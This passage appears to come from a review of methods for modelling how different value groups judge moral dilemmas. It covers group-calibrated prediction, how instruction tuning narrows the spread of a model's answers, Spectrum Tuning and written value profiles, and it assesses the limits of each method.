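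On a dataset of moral questions, this method chose the right reply 58.1% of the time with a small Llama model, compared with 55.1% when the profile was written into the prompt. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%. Random choice between two replies would be right half the time, so these gains are modest. On a second dataset, about qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the method's accuracy rose from 59.0% with the small model to 68.4% with the larger one. The moral labels may be the problem, since only three crowd workers scored each reply.

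The test scenarios were separate from the examples, and the method can use a new profile without any training. But Adams and colleagues generated the profiles artificially, so the results don't show whether the chosen replies would satisfy anyone with those values. A list of concerns also isn't an ethical theory, because two people could both care greatly about others' welfare but disagree about whether that concern permits breaking a promise.

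### Calibration by value group

The methods above choose a single answer. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, instead predict probabilities and try to make them reliable within each value group. When a model predicts a 70% chance of approval, people should approve about 70% of the time. As with shares of answers, a model can meet this standard for the whole population but fail it for every group.

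They form groups by clustering the reasons people give, by using an existing list of values, or by using traits such as age and ethnicity. The model learns a vector for each group and adds it to its representation of the text. Training minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σ α_k KL(P_k‖Q_k) + λ₂ Σ ‖v_k‖²

where P_k is the real distribution of answers in group k, Q_k is based on the model's predictions, and v_k is the group's vector. The second term penalises a mismatch within a group, and α_k gives more weight to groups whose answers are unusual. The third keeps the vectors small. Parappan and Henao report better predictions and better calibration across value groups than earlier methods on several datasets, including Value Kaleidoscope's.

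The group penalty can count against a perfect forecast, though. The researchers calculate Q_k as the share of predictions above the group's real approval rate, not as the average predicted probability. A prediction equal to that rate counts as half. If 70% of a group approve in every case and the model correctly predicts 70% each time, Q_k is 50% and the model is penalised. The prediction-error term, by contrast, favours the correct forecast.

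Parappan and Henao tested their models on a held-out 20% of each dataset. But when they group people by their reasons, they need a person's explanation of the judgment they are predicting to choose the group, and an explanation such as "She gave her word, and that settles it" reveals a good deal about the answer. An entirely new group would have no learned vector, so researchers would have to assign its members to an existing group. That might be reasonable for an unusual utilitarian, but not for the first pluralist they encounter.

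### Why training can narrow the range of answers

Sorensen found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at adapting to different people's judgments and at matching the spread of human answers. These methods also make models repeat a few answers when a question has many good ones. Base models did better on these measures but followed instructions poorly. Other results are consistent with this. OpenAI's preference-trained model was overconfident on OpinionQA, and Shi and Haupt found that extra training made simulated philosophers more alike.

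A simple calculation shows how rewards can cause this. Suppose 70% of utilitarians approve of breaking the promise, and a model earns a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen utilitarian. If it says "approve" with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest when p is 1. The best strategy is to approve every time. If training instead rewards the model for the logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's real answer, the expected reward is

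0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.7. Both methods use the same human answers, but only the second teaches the model how much people disagree.

Sorensen proposes Spectrum Tuning as a remedy. He put more than 40 datasets into a common format in which the model must infer from the prompt what kind of answers are wanted and how varied they should be. Training on them improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism, and reduced the repetition. A system based on Spectrum Tuning then achieved the best results so far at predicting individuals' subjective judgments.

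Sorensen also summarised people's values in short written profiles, inferred from their earlier judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgments, and grouping people by profile predicted their answers far better than using the same number of demographic groups. Profiles are promising for people outside the training groups because a researcher can describe a new person's values without training a new vector.

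Another approach is to train models directly on the share of each group that gives each answer. SubPOP is a collection of American survey results, broken down by subgroup, made for this kind of training. A demanding test for ethical views would train a model on the answers of utilitarians and deontologists, then have it predict pluralists' answers to new dilemmas. A model that had only learned to place everyone between the two theories might get the pluralists' average right, but it would probably miss how their answers change as the stakes rise.
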